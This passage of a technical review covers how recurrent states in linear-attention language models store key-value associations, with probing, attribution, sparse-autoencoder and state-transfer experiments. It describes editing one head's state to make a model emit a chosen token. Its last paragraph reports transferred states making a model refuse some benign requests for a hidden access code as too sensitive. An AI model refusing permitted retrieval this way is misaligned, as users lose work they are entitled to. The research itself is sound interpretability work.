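In the identity example, one list of pairs is a rotation of the other. If a whole model behaved the same after such a rotation, its coordinate axes would be arbitrary, and we would have no reason to expect a single column of the state to mean anything. Nazari and Rusch prove that the recurrences of DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet give the same reads after such a rotation. Multiplying every key and query by the same rotation R changes the state from S to S Rᵀ, and the two rotations cancel in the read because S Rᵀ R q = S q.

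Tumma, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *LinQuant*, extend the analysis to other designs, looking for equivalent computations that lose less accuracy in low-precision arithmetic. Besides rotation, they consider stretching each key channel by some factor and shrinking the matching query channel by the same factor. Both changes preserve every dot product between a key and a query, but some recurrences also depend on other quantities:

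| Recurrence | Rotating keys and queries | Rescaling key and query channels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, Mamba-2 | same output | same output |
| DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet | same output | different output |
| Gated linear attention | different output | same output |
| Kimi Delta Attention | different output | different output |

A separate decay factor for each key channel lets each column of the state decay at its own rate, so mixing the columns changes what the head forgets. The delta rule depends on the lengths of the keys and the angles between them, which rotation preserves but rescaling does not. Kimi Delta Attention uses both per-channel decay and the delta rule, so its individual columns are meaningful, at least in how long they keep their content. In all of these designs, rotating the values only rotates every read.

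*WriteSAE* (2026) reports that the decay gate and the write strength in Qwen3.5 are each a single number per head. The recurrence therefore has no preferred key axes, but the parts around it do. In the typical layer that Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe, the short convolution, SiLU and the output gate treat each channel separately, so a rotation changes their results.

These axes narrow the search for pairs but don't determine them uniquely. SiLU pushes negative entries towards zero, but they stay negative. If keys and values had no negative entries, the identity matrix could only come from keys along the two axes, because any other list needs negative products to cancel positive ones. But most matrices would still be ambiguous. The matrix with rows (3, 2) and (5, 7) results from storing (3, 5) under (1, 0) and (2, 7) under (0, 1), but also from storing (2, 1.5) under (1, 0) and (2, 7)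 under (0.5, 1). A delta-rule head also stores residuals, which can have negative entries even if the values have none. A stronger assumption, for example that all writes come from a sparse dictionary, could narrow the choice further, but the recovered pairs would be reliable only if that assumption held.

### Why singular vectors need not be stored pairs

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into outer products whose key-side vectors are all perpendicular to each other, as are their value-side vectors. If the singular values all differ, this split is unique apart from signs. Its components can be the stored pairs only if the stored keys were perpendicular to each other and the stored values were too.

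The two-key example from earlier sections shows what happens otherwise. The keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the additive state has these components:

| Singular value | Key side | Value side |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.63 | (0.45, −0.89) | (0.71, −0.71) |

The stronger component links the sum of the two keys to the sum of the two values, and the weaker one links the difference between the keys to the difference between the values, so neither component is a pair that the head stored.

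Keys in trained models overlap heavily. In *SinkState*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the queries, keys and values of three hybrid models, Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B (whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2) and Kimi Linear, on 32 book sequences of about 64,000 tokens each. They then repeated the measurement with random tokens. A single direction accounted for 39% to 74% of the total squared length of a head's queries, keys or values in the books, and 72% to 90% with random tokens. The directions also barely changed over time. In the books, the top eight directions from the first thousand tokens still captured 71% to 88% at the end.

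The strongest directions therefore can't depend much on what the text says. If every key contains the same component c, the state contains the sum of all the values stored under c, and this sum can easily outweigh any individual pair. Jiang and colleagues found that 2 to 15 singular components, out of up to 128, made up 99% of a state's squared size, and that 2 to 16 were enough to reproduce 99% of its output. This is a good reason to compress the states, as their system does, but a particular association may be in the remaining 1%.

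Peng and colleagues measured the size of the entries and the effective rank of the state matrices in RWKV models with 1.5 billion parameters. These measurements describe each matrix as a whole and don't identify individual stored pairs. Entries in RWKV-7 were around 1 in size, while RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 regularly produced outliers in the thousands. Beyond 32 tokens of context, RWKV-7 also had the lowest effective rank. Peng and colleagues suggest that it stores information more compactly, but a low rank could equally mean that it stores less.

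### Exact weights from recorded keys, values and gates

Recording the writes removes the ambiguity, because the researcher no longer has to infer the pairs. With every token's key, value and gates, the researcher can expand the recurrence and compute exactly how much each past value contributes to a given read. These contributions form a table of weights similar to the one softmax attention computes in normal operation.

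*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) used such expansions to apply explanation methods designed for transformers to recurrent models. Its weights also account for the convolutions, activations and normalisation around the recurrence. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) derived such an expansion for an RWKV-6 model to compare it with six transformers. The printed formula multiplies the whole dot product of key and query by the decay. This is exact only if all channels decay equally, which they don't in RWKV-6.

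In a plain DeltaNet, each stored value's weight in the output is its write strength times the overlap between the query and the value's effective key. Later writes keep changing that effective key. *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (2025) gives a similar expansion for RWKV-7.

In the two-key example with β = 1, the weights are:

| Query | First value, additive | Second value, additive | First value, delta | Second value, delta |
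|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.48 | 0.8 |

The query (0, 1) is at right angles to the first key, so the additive rule gives the first value no weight. Under the delta rule, the second write changed the first value's effective key, so the read includes that value with its sign reversed. An additive model can also have negative weights if a key and a query point in opposing directions, but in a delta-rule model the corrections alone can produce them. Softmax weights are never negative and add up to one, so a heat map designed for them would be misleading here.

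Even exact weights depend on how one expands the recurrence. If the weights multiply residuals rather than values, the first token's weight for the query (0, 1) is 0 instead of −0.48, although the read is the same. Anyone who says that a token contributed nothing therefore has to specify which vector the weight multiplies.

This method uses the history of the state as well as the state itself, so two different texts that leave the same matrix can still have different weights. In Qwen3.5-4B, each token adds about 149,000 numbers to the record of keys, values and gates across the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, so after about 85 tokens the record is larger than all the recurrent states combined.

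### Tracing a response back to its words

A weight in one layer measures how strongly a read uses the value from a given position, but in deeper layers that value already mixes information from many tokens. Finding out which words of a prompt affected a response therefore requires tracing their influence through the whole model. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models with softmax attention, Gated DeltaNet or both.

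The method runs the model twice on the same response, first with the original prompt and then with the words under study replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. The quantity to explain is the difference between the response's log-probabilities in the two runs. The method then works backwards through the model, dividing this difference among the inputs of each operation until every replaced token has a positive or negative share. The shares add up exactly to the measured difference.

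DeltaTrace's contributions add up this way because it uses the actual change between the two runs. Ordinary gradients would not, because they describe only infinitesimal changes. Suppose an operation multiplies a by b, and a rises from 1 to 3 while b rises from 2 to 5. The product rises from 2 to 15, an increase of 13. If a changes first, it accounts for 4 of the increase and b for 9. If b changes first, a accounts for 10 and b for 3. Averaging the two orders gives 7 to a and 6 to b. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the old state, key, value and gates can all change at once, so DeltaTrace divides the change in the layer's reads in two opposite orders, following each token's influence through all the later updates, and averages the results.

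Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method, on Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how much of the annotated evidence was among each method's highest-ranked tokens. Each method could select 10% of the tokens in the first three tasks and 30% in the last two.

| Task | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Find two values of one key | 60.5% | 83.5% |
| Find eight values of one key | 22.3% | 26.4% |
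| Find the values of eight keys | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Follow a variable through ten assignments | 81.9% | 94.2% |
| HotpotQA, questions with all supporting facts selected | 58.3% | 95.8% |

Another test masked the highest-ranked tokens step by step. The response's score fell faster with DeltaTrace's ranking than with FlashTrace's on 9 of 13 tasks. The exceptions included the task of finding the values of eight keys.

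These are good results for the whole method, but Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid whose softmax layers can retrieve the evidence from their cache. The scores therefore don't measure how accurately the method follows information through the recurrent states. Running the same test on a purely recurrent model would measure that. The shares also depend on what replaces the words, because a different replacement would produce a different change to explain.

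### How well trained DeltaNets fit their own pairs

With recorded keys, one can also test the simplest prediction of the pair-store view, that multiplying a later state by a key returns the matching value. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTT*, measured something close to this in models with about 540 million parameters. They ran each model on the same text of about 32,000 tokens, then compared how well the initial and final states mapped all the keys to their values.

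The mean squared error fell by 70.9% in a DeltaNet whose state started at zero, by 76.4% in a DeltaNet with a learned initial state, and by 81.9% in DeltaTTT. DeltaTTT passes the prediction of one delta-rule matrix through an activation function to a second matrix, which refines it. A state of zeros returns zero for every key, so the first model's initial error is the average squared size of the values. The remaining 29% of that error means a typical read differs from its value by a bit more than half the value's length.

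The 71% reduction in squared error is too large for a store of unrelated pairs. Each head has a 64 by 64 state. If the 32,000 values were unrelated to their keys, even the best matrix could remove only about 0.2% of the squared error, because it has 64 columns to fit 32,000 examples. Most of the 71% must therefore come from regularities that many tokens share. Some regularity is unavoidable, since a layer computes a token's key and value from the same vector. The regression view explains this result better than the pair-store view, because a fitted matrix can predict a value without storing that particular token.

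One would have to compare a read with reads from other tokens' keys to find out whether it also contains something specific to its own token. An average over all tokens could hide a few distinctive pairs, because they would hardly affect it.

Li and colleagues also tested how often the models found a single hidden item, in the setting where they trained all three designs. On average, the ordinary DeltaNet found it 25.0% of the time, the DeltaNet with a learned initial state 40.5%, and DeltaTTT 50.5%. The models that fitted their pairs better also retrieved better, whereas better fitting did not help in the test-time-training experiments of Liu and colleagues. This is weak evidence, because there are only three designs and they differ in more than their fit.

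### A probe that finds values in models that cannot recall them

A model may fail at recall because its state lacks the answer or because it can't extract the answer. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, used a probe to separate these cases. The models had about 78,000 parameters and a single mLSTM layer, which adds outer products to a matrix under the control of gates. In each 512-token sequence, 80% of the tokens were noise placed among the key-value pairs. During training, recall accuracy either stayed near chance, at about 3%, or suddenly rose above 90%.

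For each pair, Aquino-Michaels took the key that the model had computed when it wrote the pair and multiplied the state at query time by it. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, then learned to predict the value token from the result. The test used sequences that the probe had not seen. As a control, the same procedure used the key of a different pair from the same sequence. Some models had trained with a modified read that makes the singular values of the matrix more equal:

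| Models | Model's own accuracy | Probe with the right key | Probe with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failed, ordinary read | 3% to 14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| 7 failed, modified read | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 successful, ordinary read | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 successful, modified read | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

Aquino-Michaels concludes that the failed models had stored about half of the associations but had not learned to read them. In line with this, improving the writes did not help. The ordinary model's state had an effective rank of 2.6, and 3 of 16 runs learned the task. Delta-rule writes kept the effective rank at 9.9, but only 2 of 16 runs learned the task.

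However, the probe worked only with the key from the value's position, where the short convolution had already mixed the value token into the key. The right key may therefore reveal the value by itself. The control does not rule this out, because a wrong key would reveal some other value. Multiplying the right key by a state from a different sequence would show how much of the 52% comes from the matrix. Successful models scored higher, which suggests that the matrix does contribute, although training may also have changed their keys.

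Aquino-Michaels also replaced the model's learned query with the stored key. Accuracy in successful models fell from 93–97% to 19–40%, so the stored key is a poor address for the model even though it works well for a probe trained on it. The stored key contains part of the value token, which isn't yet available to the model when it forms the query. The learned query can therefore match only the rest of the key, and the later parts of the network have adapted to the reads that such queries produce.

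### A probe that finds almost nothing in a model that recalls perfectly

Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, found nearly the opposite. The model was a DeltaNet variant with two blocks, about 14 million parameters and one 64 by 64 state per block. Each key blended a learned vector with a fixed random vector for the token. Each sequence linked 32 tokens in a random cycle, and the model had to name the successor of one of them. It chose the correct token from the 32 candidates 99.95% of the time, compared with 3.1% for random guessing.

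The first state was necessary for this. When Larson set it to zero before the question, accuracy fell to between 0.02% and 3.4% in the three trained models. Setting the second state to zero left accuracy above 99%.

Larson then fitted ridge probes on 24,576 examples to predict the vector of the right value. The input was either a read from one of the states or the last hidden vector before the model's output. The controls used shuffled data for the fit. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the predicted and the right vector:

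| Input to the probe | Probe | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the first state | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Read from the second state | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Last hidden vector | 0.894 | 0.094 |

The first state must contain the information, because the model can't answer without it, yet the probe on its read did hardly better than the control. Larson warns against concluding that no linear readout could work or that the storage is nonlinear. The probes come from a single training run. Larson also chose the penalty strength using the test examples, but that would tend to make the scores too high, so it can't explain the failure.

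### What could explain the difference

One likely reason the results differ is the address used for the read. Aquino-Michaels read with the key recorded when the pair was written and got nothing useful from keys at other positions. Larson used vectors from the model's query pathways. If the recorded keys also work in Larson's model, the two results are compatible, and the probe for the first state used the wrong address.

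The two probes also had different targets. Picking the right token is top-1 retrieval, which can succeed even when the read is noisy, while Larson required the probe to reconstruct a vector. Reconstruction is harder still because a read has only 64 entries and the model's token embeddings have 256. If the targets were such embeddings and pointed evenly in all directions, even a perfect linear probe on the read would reach an average cosine of only about 0.5. The states then couldn't meet Larson's success threshold of 0.9, but the last hidden vector still could. However, the measured cosine of 0.118 is far below 0.5, so dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

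Finally, the important state in Larson's model is in the first block, and its output passes through a feed-forward network and the whole second block before it becomes an answer. The state could therefore return a code that only these later layers turn into the value. A one-block model has fewer layers after its state, so the state may have to store values in a more direct form.

These explanations are easy to separate. One could apply Aquino-Michaels's procedure to Larson's model, using recorded keys and choosing among the 32 candidates, and then train the same probe after each step between the first state and the output. If the recorded keys recover the value from the state, the problem was the address. If the value appears only after the feed-forward network, the state holds something that the network has to translate into the value.

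Yarden and colleagues used a third kind of probe on their much larger Mamba-2 models. They replaced the phone numbers with 20 possible professions and trained a linear probe on each layer's full state, without any key. The prompt had named the person in advance, so the state could store that person's profession in a special place. The probes and the models' own answers both improved when the word "target" marked that person's entry, and the probes then succeeded from earlier layers. In these models, failure coincided with poor storage, whereas Aquino-Michaels attributes failure to poor reading. Both can be right, because the large models had already learned to recall from their states, while the small ones had not.

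### Why a KV cache is easier to interpret

Key-value pairs can be read directly from a KV cache because each is stored separately, whereas all the writes to a recurrent state overlap in the same numbers. Some interpretability researchers therefore expect linear attention to be harder to understand than softmax attention.

*TokenGate* (2026) speeds up models by dropping unimportant tokens from the KV cache. In its version for Qwen3.5-2B, the softmax layers can drop these tokens' entries. The Gated DeltaNet layers up to the point where the method selects tokens still keep a state built from the full prompt, because individual tokens can't be removed from that state in the same way.

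But the cache has one entry per position, not one per fact. In deeper layers, a token's entry can contain information from many other tokens, and one fact can be spread over several entries. A researcher can also get a separate entry for every token from a linear-attention layer by recording its keys, values and gates, which takes a similar amount of memory. The cache's advantage is that the model already has to keep it in order to run.

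A recurrent state has the advantage of being a bottleneck. Apart from the last few tokens in the convolution's buffer, everything a recurrent layer carries forward from the past passes through a matrix of fixed size. Larson could therefore test whether the first block's memory was necessary by setting a single matrix to zero. The same test is much harder for one phone number, because no particular set of entries in the state belongs to that number. In a cache, a researcher can delete the entries at the number's positions, although later entries may contain copies of it.

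## Whether single writes can be decomposed, replaced and edited

Setting a whole state to zero can show that a model depends on it, but changing one stored item requires a smaller unit. The obvious candidate is the outer product that a single token adds. One final matrix isn't enough to recover these products, because many different sets of outer products add up to the same matrix. But researchers can look for outer products that recur across millions of states from the same head.

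### A dictionary of outer products

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's internal vectors from a learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a coefficient for each dictionary element and keeps only the largest few. Its decoder multiplies each selected element by its coefficient and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts to bring the sum close to the original vector. Interpretability researchers use the method because a single entry of an internal vector usually reflects many unrelated things, while a dictionary element is often active only on one recognisable kind of text, such as place names.

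*WriteSAE*, by Jack Young, restricts each element of a sparse autoencoder to an outer product c aᵀ, where c is the content and a is the address. Each element then has the same form as the product that a token adds to the state. For a 128 by 128 state, an element needs only 256 numbers. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the flattened state would need 16,384 numbers per element, and each element would be a full matrix that could blend many writes.

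Young trained these dictionaries on Qwen3.5-0.8B, using about five million states from each head. Each dictionary has 2,048 elements, with 32 active at a time. The training data were accumulated states, not individual writes, so the elements need not resemble writes. In the head that Young studied most, 316 elements were active on held-out text. For 222 of them, the average cosine similarity with the model's own write at the same tokens was 0.26. The other 94 had almost no similarity. One element was active at delimiters beside list numbers, and another on fragments of names that the text had just introduced.

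The individual elements changed when Young repeated the training from different random starts. The number of elements in each group stayed similar, but fewer than 1% of the elements reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The elements are therefore one workable way to describe the states, but there is no evidence that the model uses them as units.

### Replacing one write

In the main test, Young subtracted the product β v kᵀ that a token had just added, inserted the element with the largest coefficient, scaled by that coefficient, and let the model complete its prediction. In two comparison runs, Young inserted either nothing or a random element of the same strength. The table shows the median change in the model's next-token probabilities for each run, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions.

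| Layer | Positions | Learned element | Write deleted | Random element | Learned element beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The learned element disturbed the predictions less than deletion did at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. Random elements did more harm than deletion, so the replacement has to point in a suitable direction.

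Deletion is easy to beat, though, and it is an odd baseline for a delta-rule head. Young's deletion cancels only the addition of the new value, so the head still erases the old content but puts nothing in its place. A fairer baseline would cancel both the erasure and the addition.

An element's similarity to the write it replaced made almost no difference to how often it beat deletion. Elements with a negative cosine to the write beat deletion 91.5% of the time, and elements with a cosine of at least 0.3 did so 92.7% of the time. If elements succeeded by doing the job of the missing write, the most similar ones should have done clearly better. In one head of a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, Young found six elements that matched the writes almost perfectly, with a median cosine of 0.997, but learned elements in that head beat deletion at only 48.3% of 395 positions, about the rate expected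 by chance.

The inserted element may instead be restoring the state's dominant direction. The element with the largest coefficient is the most prominent in the state, and in layer 9 the largest singular value is about seven times the second. Young also trained a flat dictionary, rebuilt the state from it, and inserted the leading singular component of the result. This beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for the dictionary of outer products. Young's explanation is that decay leaves one outer product dominating the state, and both methods find it. Young attributes the failure in the DeltaNet to its lack of decay, which makes the dominant direction reflect the whole history instead of recent tokens. The next control to run is inserting the state's own leading singular component, without any dictionary.

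The result also doesn't carry over reliably to other models. In one head of Qwen3.5-4B, the learned element beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, although the dictionary for that head had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the smaller model. In RWKV-7, the learned element beat deletion at 45.3% of positions.

The elements also seem to matter little for ordinary text. Deleting all 222 write-like elements wherever they were active raised the loss by 0.005 bits per token over 20 passages, while random outer products of the same size raised it by 0.226. An increase this small is hard to reconcile with the divergences in the table. Young also reports medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual elements, roughly a thousandth of the table's values.

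### What Mamba-2 writes

The replacement test did work in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, where replacing a write with a learned element did better than deleting it at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. The learned elements resemble the model's own writes less in Mamba-2 (median cosine 0.06) than in Gated DeltaNet (0.26). Young describes Mamba-2's write as diagonal and gives this as the reason for the difference.

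Mamba-2 writes the outer product v kᵀ, not a diagonal matrix as Young describes. Only the factor that multiplies the old state is diagonal. Young's appendix gives the state 128 by 64 entries and uses outer products as the random control, but a diagonal write could fill at most 64 of those 8,192 entries. Gated linear attention, which Young also classes as diagonal, writes outer products too. The added term has rank one in all of these models, so its rank can't explain why their elements differ.

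### A formula for the effect of an edit

Young also derived a formula for how an edit to the state changes a token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The state of a Gated DeltaNet head follows

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Suppose the model processes the same text twice, and in the second run someone adds c aᵀ to the state after token s. The head's later keys, values and gates come from the layers below, which the edit doesn't affect. The new writes are therefore the same in both runs and cancel in the difference D between the two states:

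D_t = α_t D_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

Up to this point the derivation is exact. If the address a is at right angles to all later keys, the bracket has no effect and only the decay remains. The difference at token t is then G c aᵀ, where G is the product of the decay gates since the edit, and a query returns G (aᵀq_t) c. The last step compares c with the token's output embedding u, the vector that the model uses to score that token:

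change in logit ≈ G × (aᵀq_t) × (cᵀu)

An edit should raise a token's logit if the gates have not erased the edit, the query matches its address, and its content points towards the token.

The formula leaves out several effects. Later keys may overlap with a. After the read, the layer also normalises, gates and projects the result. Without the projection, the last product isn't defined, because c has 128 entries and an output embedding has more. Later layers transform the result further. They can also pick up the edit's effect at tokens between s and t and carry it forward through their own states and caches.

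Young makes up for the missing parts by fitting G to the measured effects, with a separate value for each combination of text, element and token, although he describes the formula in the main text as having no fitted parameters. The fit gives a median R² per element of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction. But fitting G separately to each case leaves little for the formula itself to predict.

A harder test used the formula to choose 2,000 single-position edits in advance. The logit moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the formula did not predict the size of the change. Its R² was −0.06, slightly worse than predicting the average change every time. The formula also failed on Qwen3.5-4B and Mamba-2, with R² values of −0.05 and −0.07.

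### How later writes wear down a change

A rounding error in the state follows the same equation as a deliberate edit, so research on compressing states also shows how long edits last. Suppose an edit with the address (0.6, 0.8) is followed by a write under the key (1, 0), with β = 1 and no decay. The write removes the part of the address along its key and leaves (0, 0.8). A query of (0.6, 0.8) returned the edit's full content before the write but returns only 0.64 of it afterwards, while Young's formula would still predict the full content. If the write's key had equalled the edit's address, the write would have erased the edit completely.

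In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much delta-rule corrections shrink rounding errors in the states of Qwen3.8-27B. They recorded the keys, values, queries and gates of 32 heads on four texts, added one rounding error to each state at token 256, and followed it for 7,936 more tokens. For comparison, they computed each correction from an error-free copy of the state, so that only the decay gates could shrink the error. This made the total squared error in the reads 26.8 times larger for 6-bit rounding and 18.7 times larger for 8-bit rounding.

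Like Young's formula, the comparison run keeps the gates and drops the delta-rule terms. Young argues that an element's address overlaps with few later keys, and rounding errors may well overlap with more. But keys in trained hybrids share a large common component, so an address could overlap with few later keys only if it had little overlap with that component.

An error along a frequently used key disappears within a few strong writes, while an error orthogonal to every later key fades only through the gates' decay. The gates that let a head keep an association for thousands of tokens therefore also let it keep errors. Across all 2,304 recurrent heads of Qwen3.8-27B, Yao and colleagues found that heads with slower decay accumulated larger errors (a rank correlation of 0.80). The slowest quarter of heads accounted for 52.5% of the total squared error. In Kimi Linear, the slowest quarter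 of key channels accounted for 78.8%.

Errors accumulate if the model rounds its states after every token. With uniform 6-bit rounding, Qwen3.8-27B's average score on seven long reasoning tasks fell from 80.6% to 45.0%. Yao and colleagues restored it to 80.6% with about 6.4 bits per number by giving more precision to slow heads with large errors and to the key channels that affect reads most.

Errors in the short convolution can also damage the recurrent states. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond K/V Caches*, set the convolution buffers of Qwen3.5-9B to zero partway through a text. The buffers refill within a few tokens, but until then the model computes wrong keys and values and writes them to its states. After four tokens, the researchers restored either the correct states or the correct buffers. Four tokens later, predictions differed from the undisturbed model's by a KL divergence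 of 0.007 with restored states and 0.070 with restored buffers, so the lasting damage was mainly in the states.

### Edits to generated text

Young used the formula in reverse to make a model produce a particular token. The best content for raising a token's logit is the token's output embedding, mapped back through the head's output projection. Young wrote this content to one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of the model's own writes, and then let the model generate 20 tokens.

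If the target token initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th among the model's predictions, it appeared in all 300 edited continuations, compared with 33.3% without the edit. Targets that fitted the context poorly, most of them ranked 10,000th or lower, never appeared. Across all targets, the edit raised the success rate from 8.3% to 25.0%, but doubling the edit's strength lowered it to 16.7%. The same procedure had no effect in 3,600 trials on Mamba-2.

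The experiment shows that changing one head's state can steer a model, but it isn't evidence for the dictionary, because the content comes from the model's own weights and would have been the same if Young had never trained a sparse autoencoder. The 300 trials also aren't fully independent, since they reuse 30 texts at five positions each.

Edits that used the dictionary had weaker effects. Removing one element wherever it was active lowered the probability of the token it promotes most by about 11%. That token typically ranked about 68,000th at those positions, so the change could hardly affect the text. Adding the element at other positions had no significant effect.

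In another edit, on Qwen3.5-4B, Young increased the coefficients of the elements most active at sentence boundaries while the model wrote. At the most effective strength, line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2, while random elements at twice that strength raised the count to 19.0. The same approach with elements for proper nouns in another layer changed nothing. Young reports that the dictionary for the line-break edit came from the smaller model without retraining. If so, the states of the two models must have something in common. Moving whole states between models can test this more directly.

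### Copying a state into another model

When a service switches models in the middle of a conversation, the new model normally has to read the whole conversation from the start. Several research groups have tried passing the first model's memory to the new one instead. Some Qwen models suit this because their recurrent states have the same number of layers, heads and entries, even though the models differ in size or version.

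In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) moved states from Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model read 4,096 tokens of a book, and the larger one then predicted the text that followed. Villani translated the KV cache of the attention layers with fitted linear maps. For the recurrent states, he compared plain copying with a bilinear map, which multiplies each head's state by one fitted matrix on the left to mix its rows and another on the right to mix its columns. The table gives the average loss in nats per token over 64 books.

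| Memory given to the 9B model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Its own, from reading the text | 2.161 |
| Translated cache, copied recurrent states | 2.291 |
| Translated cache, mapped recurrent states | 2.368 |
| Translated cache only | 3.115 |
| None | 3.246 |
| Translated cache and mapped states from a different book | 3.316 |

The 4B model had a loss of 2.307 when it continued the text itself. The cache was almost useless without the recurrent states, and copying entry by entry worked better than the fitted map. "Recurrent states" includes the convolution buffers, so the matrices may not account for all of the benefit. The last row shows that the benefit depends on the content of the right book, not just on having a typical state.

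Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, moved states in both directions between Qwen3.5-27B and its successor Qwen3.8-27B. They measured how far the receiving model's predictions diverged from those it makes after reading the text itself. All four rows use fitted maps for the attention cache:

| Recurrent states | Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.8 to Qwen3.5 |
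|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.323 | 0.315 |
| Copied | 0.060 | 0.044 |
| Bilinear map | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| Receiver's own | 0.013 | 0.014 |

Copying achieved 85% to 90% of the possible improvement over zeros. The bilinear map did even better, in contrast to Villani's result. Kvedaras and Rasymas describe the fitted maps as far from the identity in most heads, because the difference between one of the two matrices and the identity is spread over about 90 of 128 directions. This count doesn't measure how much the map changes those directions.

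Copying failed when the layouts differed. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 36 recurrent layers, while Qwen3.8-27B has 48, and copying states from the 27B model into Flash-Next layers at similar depths gave a divergence of 3.90. With trained bilinear maps, Flash-Next recalled 86% of hidden items, close to the 89% it reached with its own memory. With the recurrent states set to zero, it recalled only 13%, even though its average divergence was nearly as low as with the maps.

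### Why a closer copy can work worse

Villani's fitted map rebuilt the larger model's states more accurately than copying did, but led to worse predictions. Cai and colleagues found something similar when they moved states from Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B. A correction that cut the relative squared error of the states from 1.01 to 0.28 raised the divergence of the predictions from 0.65 to 0.69. A state of zeros would have a relative error of 1, so by this measure the uncorrected state hardly resembled the target, even though it gave the better predictions.

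Squared error counts every entry of the matrix equally, but queries use some key channels much more than others. Yao and colleagues added errors of equal size to single key channels and measured the next read. In Qwen3.8-27B, the squared error in the read was on average 117 times larger for the most influential eighth of a head's channels than for the least influential eighth. A map can therefore achieve a low overall error by fitting channels that hardly affect the read. The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which are also trained on squared error. Young suspects that this is why the 4B dictionary failed the replacement test.

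### What the models must have in common

A copied state is useful only if the receiving model's queries match the keys the other model wrote with, and its later layers can use the other model's values. Villani's two models must therefore agree fairly well on both keys and values, head by head.

Such agreement would be surprising in models trained separately from different random starts. Renumbering a network's heads, or the channels within a head, doesn't change what the network computes if the weights are rearranged to match, so we should not expect separate training runs to produce the same numbering. Perhaps Qwen's developers started one model from another's weights, or trained them in some other way that kept them aligned. If so, the results may not apply to unrelated models.

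Cai and colleagues' method depends even more on shared channel numbering. Each entry of a new state is a weighted sum of the entries at the same row and column in eight source matrices, plus a constant, and the weights are the same for all 16,384 positions. This map can combine heads and layers, but it can't rotate or renumber the channels within a head. With this map and further trained corrections, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.0% on five benchmarks after taking over from the 4B model, compared with 71.4% for the 4B model alone and 81.3% for the 27B model with its own memory.

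Their agreement is incomplete. In a related version of the system, replacing the converted recurrent states with the 27B model's own cut the divergence from 0.59 to 0.10. Replacing the converted attention cache instead cut it only to 0.34, so the recurrent states were the larger source of error.

None of these experiments shows that a transfer preserves individual key-value pairs. Villani measured the average loss over the next 64 tokens, which a good summary of the book could also lower. Kvedaras and Rasymas tested recall, and after a transfer their 27B models found hidden access codes in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. But the models found none of the codes when the recurrent states were kept and the attention cache was emptied. They also found none with the cache alone, which fits the earlier finding that a hybrid's recurrent states help direct the lookup in its cache.

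Habits transferred between the models more visibly. Qwen3.5-27B begins 32% of its answers to a set of reading questions with a stray space, and Qwen3.8-27B never does. With states copied from Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 began 28% of its answers this way, but the bilinear map removed the habit. Mapped states from Qwen3.8 made Qwen3.5 refuse 6 of 100 requests for a hidden access code as too sensitive. With their own states, Qwen3.5 refused none of these requests and Qwen3.8 refused two.
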